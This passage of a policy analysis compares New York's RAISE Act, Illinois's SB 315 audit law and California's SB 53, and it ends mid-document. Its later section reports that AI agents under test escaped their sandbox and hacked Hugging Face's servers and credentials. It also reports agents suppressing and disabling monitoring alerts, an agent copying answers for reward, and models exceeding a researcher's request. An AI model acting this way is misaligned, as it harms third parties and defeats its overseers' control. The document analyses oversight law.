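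Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners.

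The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This should help outsiders tell which companies the law covers, which they have struggled to do in California. But the law does not let the state reject a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous, so registration is not a license. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company in the upper tier.

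The third addition is a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), will receive the reports and registrations. From 2028 it must also publish a yearly report with anonymized incident data and any recommended changes to the law. Large frontier developers pay its costs, so it should depend less on the state budget than California's enforcers do.

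DIGIT also has more authority over individual companies than its California counterpart. In California, a large developer can change the quarterly schedule for its internal-deployment summaries by notifying the state, but in New York it needs DIGIT's agreement. A company that follows a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's must send DIGIT copies of its federal reports.

DIGIT's most open-ended power is to adopt regulations that implement the law "as needed". It may consider new reporting or publication requirements if it finds they would promote safety and transparency. The law gives three examples: further information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and sending safety frameworks to the office. DWT and Cooley note that SB 53 gives California's agency no comparable power. DWT adds that the Department of Financial Services has been a leader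 in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

### Preparations for January 2027

Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on September 21 that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be the office's deputy director. The office then had just over three months to prepare before enforcement was due to begin.

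DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. In its guidance, it instructs large frontier developers to register by January 1, 2027, and to file each internal-deployment summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by the end of April. DIGIT issued these instructions to carry out duties already in the law, without using the power to create new ones.

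Attorney General Letitia James, whose office can sue for the main penalties, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. She had announced it in January with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The center could give the state technical expertise that a small office would struggle to hire. However, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it cannot check a lab's confidential records as an auditor could.

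### Did the rewrite gut the bill?

The loss of the deployment ban is the strongest evidence that the RAISE Act moved closer to California's law. Under the June text, a company that knew its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm could not lawfully release it. The final law lets such a company release the model if it follows its own framework and publishes an accurate transparency report. The June text also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which could have stopped a release. The final text lists only civil penalties, though other state laws might still allow an injunction.

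The final law also replaced the June text's list of reportable incidents with California's narrower one, a change that drew less notice. The June text covered the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, unauthorized use of a model, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Labs would have had to report these events even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under the final law, a lab need not report stolen weights until someone is hurt. The law keeps the short reporting deadline but applies it to far fewer events.

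The change in coverage loosened the rules for some developers and tightened them for others. A start-up with no revenue that had spent $300 million on training would have had the full set of duties under the June text, but falls into the lower tier under the final law. The final law also excludes distilled models unless they pass the compute threshold themselves. However, it covers a wealthy company that trains a frontier model for $60 million, which the June text would not have done. That addition matters more as computing gets cheaper.

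The rewrite also added requirements that companies publish a report with each release, send the state summaries of risks from internal deployment, and follow their own frameworks. It also lowered the threshold for mass casualties from 100 people to more than 50. "Gutted" therefore fairly describes the changes to the bill's limits on dangerous models, but not to its disclosure rules, some of which became stronger.

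### What new rules could restore

DIGIT could restore by rule part of what the bill lost. A rule requiring companies to send it their frameworks would fit one of the law's examples. It could also ask for details of safety tests, which the June text required companies to record so that third parties could repeat them. A rule requiring companies to report stolen model weights even when nobody has been hurt also seems possible, since it would be a new reporting requirement. A company could object that the legislature had already decided which incidents companies must report.

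The office would find it harder to restore limits on what a company may do. It can't change the revenue threshold or the maximum penalties, because both are in the statute, and its power over reporting and publication doesn't appear to support a ban on deployment. Hochul told reporters in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". DIGIT could probably require a company to disclose whether it has one, but a rule requiring the company to build one would be much easier to challenge.

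An audit rule would face a similar challenge. DIGIT could ask companies to publish any audits they commission, but the law does not clearly let DIGIT require companies to hire an auditor. Gounardes is seeking that requirement through S 10373, a bill on third-party verification of developers' compliance. He introduced it on May 15, 2026, and it went to the Senate's internet and technology committee, according to the bill text on Smith Moses (2026). Illinois enacted an audit requirement less than two months later.

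## Illinois's SB 315: the first required annual audit

SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a frontier AI framework, followed it, and described its compliance truthfully. The auditor does not decide whether the developer's models are safe, and a bad report does not automatically lead to a penalty. Legislators in California and New York had included this kind of audit in draft bills but then removed it.

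### What the audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section, Section 10, contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal deployment, and false or misleading statements. The rules on incident reports, registration with the state and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the required audit does not cover them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering "the Act's obligations", which is broader than the statute's wording.

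An auditor therefore would not have to check whether a company reported a critical safety incident to the state on time. It might still examine how the company handled the incident, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents. If the company promised in its framework that engineers would alert senior managers within a day, the auditor would check whether they had.

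### Hiring the auditor

A company must start hiring auditors on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a frontier developer that first passed $500 million in revenue during 2028 would become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and would have until about April 1 to hire an auditor.

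The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Illinois's framework requirement also begins on January 1, 2028, so an auditor hired that day would have no record of compliance with it to examine. The first published reports will probably appear in late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that employs no AI specialists could apparently qualify if it had hired outside experts for earlier work. Illinois does not license auditors, keep a list of them or approve a company's choice, whereas California has separate plans to check auditors' credentials.

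Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's payment to the results. For example, a firm that owned shares in Anthropic could not audit Anthropic. But the act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a lucrative consulting contract would count. The company also chooses and pays its own auditor, which raises familiar worries about conflicts of interest.

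### What the auditor may see

The company must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. If a public report left out a model's score on a test of hacking ability, the auditor could still see it.

In return, the company may impose security rules. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid copying or removing material. Some of these rules are reasonable, since a detailed record of a bioweapons test could be dangerous if it leaked. But without notes, an auditor would find it harder to compare a January test log with a June release decision, or to defend a finding the company disputed.

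The access clause mentions only "materials". It gives the auditor no express right to interview employees or test a model, and it does not specify who settles a dispute over what is reasonably necessary. An auditor could argue that it cannot assess internal controls without talking to the people who run them. If the company refused, the auditor could disclose the refusal in its report, which must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed.

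### The report and "substantial compliance"

The report must contain:

- a description of whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out the rules and given them enough power;
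- the names of the people involved in the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
- the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The act does not define substantial compliance. In other areas of law, the phrase usually means meeting the essential requirements despite minor faults. On that reading, a company would still pass if it finished its yearly framework review two days late, but not if it skipped its only promised test for bioweapons risk. A harder case would be a company that ran nine of ten promised tests, because its auditor would have to decide how much the missing test mattered without guidance from the statute.

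Earlier wording would have left less to the auditor's judgment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, would have required auditors to list any noncompliance they identified. A second Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, added the terms "substantially complied" and "material deviations" and most of the rules about who can be an auditor.

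| Subject | May 11 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of audit duty | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's expertise | No requirement | Demonstrated competence, including experience of working with frontier safety experts |
| Financial ties | No rule | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Faults the report must list | Any noncompliance the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
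| Security rules for the auditor | Not mentioned | The company may restrict notes and copying and require on-site review |
| Redactions when the state asks for the report | Only those that federal law requires | Also those protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |

The changes made it harder for a company to hire an unqualified or compromised auditor, but reduced what the auditor must report and what the state can see.

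### Who receives the full report

The company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. As in California, the company must explain its redactions where it can do so safely.

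State officials thus have no routine right to the full report. They may ask for access, but the company can make the same redactions for them as for the public, so this right seems to add almost nothing. But the enacted law exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by demanding it during an investigation.

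### What follows an adverse finding

An adverse report does not require a company to stop using a model, delay a release or fix the problem by a certain date. The auditor does not have to alert the state, even about a serious breach. The attorney general can read the redacted report and decide whether to sue.

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in New York. Violations include failing to have an audit, publish a required document or follow the framework. An adverse audit finding is evidence of a violation but not itself a violation. A company can still be sued after a favorable finding, because the penalty clause applies to any failure to follow the framework, even if the company substantially complied. A court would consider the severity of the breach when setting the amount.

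If an auditor found a material deviation and the company then announced that it had fully complied, the announcement could be a second violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The report could also matter outside Illinois. OpenAI, for example, designed one governance framework to meet all three states' requirements. If an auditor in Illinois found that a company had violated such a framework, California's attorney general could use the published finding to start an inquiry under SB 53.

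Still, a yearly audit mostly reviews past conduct. In the February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined the company's internal evidence and reached an outside judgment about the disputed promise, but possibly not until many months after the release.

### Compliance is not safety

SB 315 requires an audit of the company's compliance, which an auditor might complete without using a model. Some descriptions of the law suggest a stronger check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), for example, refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) more precisely describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards".

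Suppose two labs are each about to release a model that might help criminals break into hospital computer networks. One lab is lax, and its framework promises only that staff will "consider cyber risk by appropriate means". An engineer there spends an afternoon asking the model for help with simple attacks, writes a one-page memo and gets a manager to sign it.

The strict lab promises that an outside team will spend three weeks using its model to attack ten simulated networks. If the model breaks into more than one, the lab will add safeguards before release. The team's results must reach the lab's safety board at least ten days before release. The team completes the work and the model breaks into none of the networks, but the results reach the board only six days before release.

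An auditor would probably find that the lax lab had substantially complied, with no material deviations. At the strict lab, the auditor would have to decide whether losing four days of review was material. If it was, the lab would have to publish a report recording a breach, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Anyone who compared only the two findings would think the lax lab was safer, although nobody there had checked whether its model could break into a hospital network.

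The act gives the auditor a few ways to criticize the lax lab. The lab's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, so it would fail if it omitted model security or internal deployment. But Illinois, like California, sets no minimum standard for them. The auditor's recommendations are supposed to improve compliance with Section 10, not the strength of the lab's tests.

The ban on misleading statements is part of Section 10, so it brings the audit closest to the question of safety. If the lax lab had announced that its model posed no serious cyber risk, the auditor could ask for the evidence, and one afternoon of testing might not be enough to make the statement reasonable. A lab could reduce its risk of violating the ban by making fewer claims.

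Audits may therefore strengthen the incentive, already present under SB 53, to write vague frameworks. They are still useful, because a strict framework is worth much more to the public if someone outside the company confirms that staff follow it. But readers need to see the framework alongside the audit report to know what a favorable result means.

### Other differences from California and New York

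Most of SB 315's remaining rules, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, match those in the other two states. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, as in New York, to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Unlike SB 53, SB 315 also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable.

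Like New York, Illinois requires large frontier developers to register and to share the cost of administering the law, but they must renew their registration every year instead of every two years. Unlike New York's AI office, the Illinois agency has no general power to adopt further rules. This matters for the audits because the act does not tell any public body to define substantial compliance or write standards for auditors.

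Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists "enhanced internal whistleblower reporting obligations" among the law's distinctive features. These obligations go beyond New York's final law but closely match California's. SB 315 also amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act to protect any employee, whatever their job, who reports a violation of the new law in good faith.

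SB 315 lets companies substitute a designated federal standard for the whole act, to the extent that they meet that standard, whereas California lets a federal standard replace only the duty to report incidents. But the Illinois agency may designate a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal rule with incident reporting and no audits would not qualify, although Congress could still pass a law that displaced SB 315 outright.

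SB 315 also makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state. Chicago, for instance, could not require its own tests before a company released a frontier model there. The clause refers only to frontier models, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as preempting local AI regulation generally. A city rule on how landlords use tenant-screening software would probably survive. SB 53 also displaces local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

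### What starts in 2027 and what starts in 2028

Lawyers and policy analysts have summarized the timetable differently. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says most of the law starts in 2027 and mentions only the audit as starting in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says "many substantive compliance obligations" start in 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says "certain obligations" do.

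The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a later start date only for the framework and the audit, so the companies' other main duties begin in 2027.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal deployment, the ban on false statements, incident reports, registration, whistleblower protections and the limit on local rules |
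| January 1, 2028 | Frontier AI frameworks and the duty to hire an auditor |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the state's first yearly report on incidents |

In 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarize risk assessments conducted under its framework, although Illinois does not require it to have a framework until a year later. Companies covered by SB 53 already have one and could presumably use it. It is less clear whether Illinois could fine a company in 2027 for violating that framework, because the duty to comply with a framework has a delayed start but the penalty clause does not.

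The wait for Illinois's framework requirement changes little in practice because the largest labs have had to publish frameworks under California law since January 2026. The audit will be the main new requirement for them in 2028.

### How the bill passed

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill had stalled in April 2025 and did not move until Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the May 11 amendment that replaced its whole text. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, 16 days after she filed the amendment.

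The audit clause caused most of the argument. On May 13, Senate Republican leader John Curran told a committee that he saw nothing to prevent "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). An amendment the following week added the competence requirement. Curran joined the bill's sponsors on the day it passed the House.

The emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the nonprofit Secure AI had asked for or recommended changes. Schweikert reports their requests together, so it is unclear from her account who sought the narrower list of faults or the wider redactions.

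OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the bill even though both expect to face its heaviest duties. OpenAI said it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. After the House vote, Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, said that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (Schweikert, 2026). Critics of the labs see a commercial motive in such endorsements.

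Pritzker presented the law as a response to federal inaction. At the signing, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, the Daily Herald reported.

### The trade groups' objections

Several technology trade associations opposed the bill, mainly because of the audit. On June 2, NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto it or at least strike the audit clause. Its *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) argued that the state had no audit method, no standards for what audits should assess and no system for certifying auditors, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. That maximum applies only to repeat violations, but the act does not exempt a company that tries and fails to find a qualified auditor.

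The House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, had already answered this complaint by pointing to a growing group of small specialist firms and to international accounting firms that could do the work. Neither NetChoice's letter nor Didech's remarks, as Schweikert reports them, named a particular firm. The delay to 2028 gives the market time to develop but doesn't guarantee enough good auditors.

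In its complaint about standards, NetChoice conflates checking whether a company followed its stated procedures with certifying that a frontier model is safe. Accountants have long had general standards for checking procedures, and an auditor could apply them to a promise of three weeks of testing before release. There is no comparable agreement on how to certify safety, but SB 315 doesn't require anyone to do that. The complaint is stronger when a framework is vague, because an auditor can't check a promise of "appropriate" testing without deciding what is appropriate. TechNet, another trade group, made this narrower point when it warned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

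The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wanted Illinois to study audits before requiring them. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) cited Virginia, which has told a state department to examine whether independent verification is feasible, what measurable standards exist and whether the state should license the verifiers. CCIA said Connecticut had taken a similar approach. A study could have helped Illinois write a clearer audit clause, but it would also have postponed the audits, and the state can still commission a study before 2028.

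The Consumer Technology Association (2026) raised a separate problem, the lack of clear rules on who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. The May 19 amendment had addressed this by not counting the original developer as the frontier developer of a version made by an unaffiliated company. Another Illinois General Assembly *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 21, deleted that language. The association's complaint was justified, because the enacted law counts computing used for both original training and later modifications but doesn't make clear how to divide responsibility between two companies.

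Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. This was mistaken, because the bill does not require audits of companies with $500 million or less in revenue. Kudon also argued that $500 million would seem modest as AI companies grew, which is a fair reason to review the threshold. His objection that Illinois was departing from a framework shared by three states is stronger, because companies can reuse their documents in all three but have to pay for an audit only in Illinois.

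Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, objected that the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The enacted security rules address much of this concern by letting a company keep every document on its own premises.

Some supporters worried that the law required too little. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that transparency, testing and auditing should be "foundational safeguards". He feared that these modest standards could become the long-term norm.

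## The Hugging Face intrusion and whether the laws are outdated

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 had been in force for six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack to California. Critics who already considered the state laws too weak could now cite a real case to argue that the laws were also out of date, though the intrusion supports some versions of that argument much better than others.

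### The intrusion and how it became public

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them, OpenAI (2026) said. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the intrusion.

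The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI later reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached credentials and some internal data. In a breach that began on July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. There is no report that anyone was physically hurt.

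The main dates in 2026 were:

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw agents going online without permission.
- June 27: a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in.
- July 21: OpenAI said its models were responsible.
- August 26: OpenAI published a technical report, which acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

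The accounts of who noticed first appear to conflict. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed unusual activity without knowing where it had led. The difference matters for reporting rules because their deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident.

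Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. In July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had left their test environments and infiltrated three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta said that a model had hacked a real system during testing. As KQED points out, other developers' silence is little evidence that they had no such incidents, since no law required them to tell the public.

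### Applying SB 53's definition

In September, California said the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the publicly known facts clearly don't fit three of them.

Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The known losses at Hugging Face were code, credentials and internal data. Even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights, the intrusion would not have counted on that basis, because nobody was hurt.

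The intrusion does not qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk because the harm was too small. The agents' conduct matches the law's description quite closely, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the law requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has described comes close to that.

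The part of the definition covering loss of control also requires death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, and it later told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. None of these events would have qualified under this part without a death or injury.

The deception item is harder to apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's exclusion for testing applies only to this item, and only to tests designed to provoke such deception. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

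The exclusion makes most sense for a case like one KQED describes at Anthropic. A researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went further than the researcher had asked. Even in that case, it is debatable whether the exclusion should cover the actions the researcher didn't request.

Public evidence of deception is the missing element in the Hugging Face attack. A model can get past a barrier unnoticed without trying to fool anyone. If OpenAI's logs showed its models hiding their actions from monitors, one could reasonably argue that OpenAI had to file a report, because the ability to take over another company's servers plausibly indicates increased catastrophic risk.

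A later case may fit better because it happened outside a test. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI would still have been the first to judge whether the behavior was deceptive and dangerous enough to report, and because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it filed one.

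### Whether New York or Illinois would have caught it

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, and New York's final text has the same "death or bodily injury" condition for model weights, according to a summary by the law firm Wiley. Even after the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, a developer could probably leave the same events unreported in all three states.

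The New York bill that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 would probably have covered the attack, because it required only an increased risk of critical harm, not an actual injury. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists autonomous behavior and the failure of safeguards among the causes of increased risk that counted. OpenAI's agents acted on their own, and its safeguards failed. The skills used to steal test answers could do far more harm in a hospital network or a payment system, which weakens any argument that the theft tells us little about the risk of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York replaced the bill's wording in March 2026, less than four months before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

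The bill also had a 72-hour reporting deadline. If the alert on June 27 had given OpenAI reasonable grounds to believe that an incident had occurred, its report would have been due on June 30, 16 days before Hugging Face's announcement. Even California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12. But OpenAI's staff looked at the alert and let the test continue, so even under a broader definition they might have decided that there was nothing to report.

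### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The strongest argument that the laws are outdated is that they require incident reports too late. If a developer must report a loss of control only after an injury, the state misses the chance to learn from earlier incidents that injured no one. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* attributes the injury condition to the bill's final amendments.

A broader rule might overwhelm the state with trivial reports. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents gives some idea of the volume. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were losses of control that the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. If they all happened within one year, the state would have received one or two reports a week, which a small office could read. Several companies using agents on a larger scale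 could produce many more, so the state would need a way to sort serious cases from minor ones.

OpenAI proposed a narrower change. In an August 22 statement, it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It described these as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

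The Hugging Face attack clearly fits OpenAI's description of a serious incident. The wording Engadget quotes would require companies to look for such incidents but does not explicitly require them to report any they find. It would also not cover an agent that reached the open internet without breaking into anything, even though OpenAI had seen agents online without permission weeks before the attack. If California adopted OpenAI's description, it would still need to add a duty to report and decide whether to include such early warning signs.

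Engadget called the proposal a surprising reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* called it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 asked for consistent rules across governments without naming SB 53. "Reversal" seems fair, since McKay reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill.

In November, a panel that Newsom had convened went further, recommending wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline, according to CalMatters. But legislators can easily repeat the original mistake. The Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test, yet a federal bill introduced on July 23, which names the attack as an example, requires reports of certain events only when they occur outside "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

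### Whether the compute threshold is going stale

The compute threshold has a different weakness. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of their capabilities. As developers find more efficient training methods, they can build equally capable models that fall below this fixed threshold.

A model that needs 10^27 operations today is at ten times the threshold. If better methods halve the requirement four times, an equally capable model will need about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. That model would be as dangerous as the original, but its developer would not have to publish a transparency report about it.

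The requirement would fall below the threshold in about three years and four months if each halving took one year, or about six years and eight months if each took two. These intervals are assumptions, but they show how a threshold that seems sensible when a legislature adopts it can miss important models a few years later.

The largest labs might remain covered for longer, because they can use efficiency gains to train stronger models instead of using less compute. Efficient models that fall outside the law would most likely come from companies that catch up later, or from large labs' smaller models. A start-up with little revenue would also avoid the heavier duties even if it crossed the compute threshold.

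A lower threshold would only delay the problem. Anthropic's federal proposal uses 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state figure, and a little more than three further halvings of the compute needed for a given capability would cancel out that reduction. Revising the threshold regularly would help more, but SB 53 requires a new law for each change, whereas SB 1047 would have left yearly updates to a state board.

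The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence for this claim, because the models came from a company that SB 53 already covered. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom worried that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller, specialized ones. The first major test of the replacement law, SB 53, involved a leading developer's most advanced systems, and the law still did not require a report. The compute threshold may well become a serious problem, but the more immediate gap was in the law's definition of an incident.

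### Danger before release

Another complaint is that the laws focus too much on a model's release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the company never planned to release the prototype that drove the attack. OpenAI would therefore never have had to publish a transparency report on that model, even though the model had already harmed another company.

Some of the danger may arise even earlier, during training. According to Axios, OpenAI's technical report found that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their normal tools failed. The training process sometimes rewarded them for it, as when one agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out and received credit for completing the task. A review just before release could find such habits only after the model had learned them.

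SB 53 does address the period before release. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal deployment, and the developer must send California quarterly summaries of its assessments of those risks, as a California Legislature analysis explains. California and New York also ask in their incident forms whether an event was associated with internal use, as New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) shows for New York, so legislators expected some incidents to happen before release.

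However, these duties do not ensure that anyone outside the company learns about a failed test in time. The quarterly summaries cover risk assessments, so a company may not have to describe each loss of control. A developer could train a model, test it, lose control of it and shut it down within one quarter. It is also unclear whether a safety test counts as internal use, so OpenAI might have had grounds in July to leave the research prototype out of its next summary.

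The laws also set no minimum standard for containing or monitoring a model. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A framework that accurately described this approach would seem to comply with SB 53, even if the monitoring was inadequate. The complaint is partly about weak requirements, which more frequent reports would not fix.

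### Whether disclosure can stop a dangerous model

Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, made a more basic criticism in June 2026, the month before the attack. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that AI was advancing so fast that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". It argued that governments should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

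The factual part of this argument is correct. If a company published an honest report that its new model could help people build biological weapons, and the release complied with the company's own framework, SB 53 would give California no power to stop it. Public pressure, customers or the company's staff might stop it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its model work and delayed the release of its Astra model, but the state laws required neither step.

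There is also evidence that companies weaken voluntary promises under pressure. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. SB 53 would let a company weaken its legally required framework in the same way, as long as it published and justified the change.

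However, a power to block releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had no plans to release the research prototype. The parts of Anthropic's proposal on development are more relevant. They would require companies to secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats, and to test those defenses regularly. Regulators who want to prevent a similar attack would need powers over testing and internal use as well as release.

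### Would SB 1047 have done better?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, became more critical of SB 53 during 2026. In February, he said it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for only a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said the audits dropped from SB 1047 might return under the next governor.

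After OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

Wiener's case is convincing on reporting. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident as one that increased the risk of critical harm, even if it caused no injury. OpenAI would have struggled to argue that an autonomous attack on another company did not qualify.

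It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but this would have helped only if someone had decided to do it, and OpenAI's staff did not stop the test after the June 27 alert. The bill's yearly audits would have begun in 2026, so the first auditor might not have finished by July. An auditor already at work might have noticed the unauthorized internet access in May, but a yearly review could easily have missed it.

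### The case for disclosure laws

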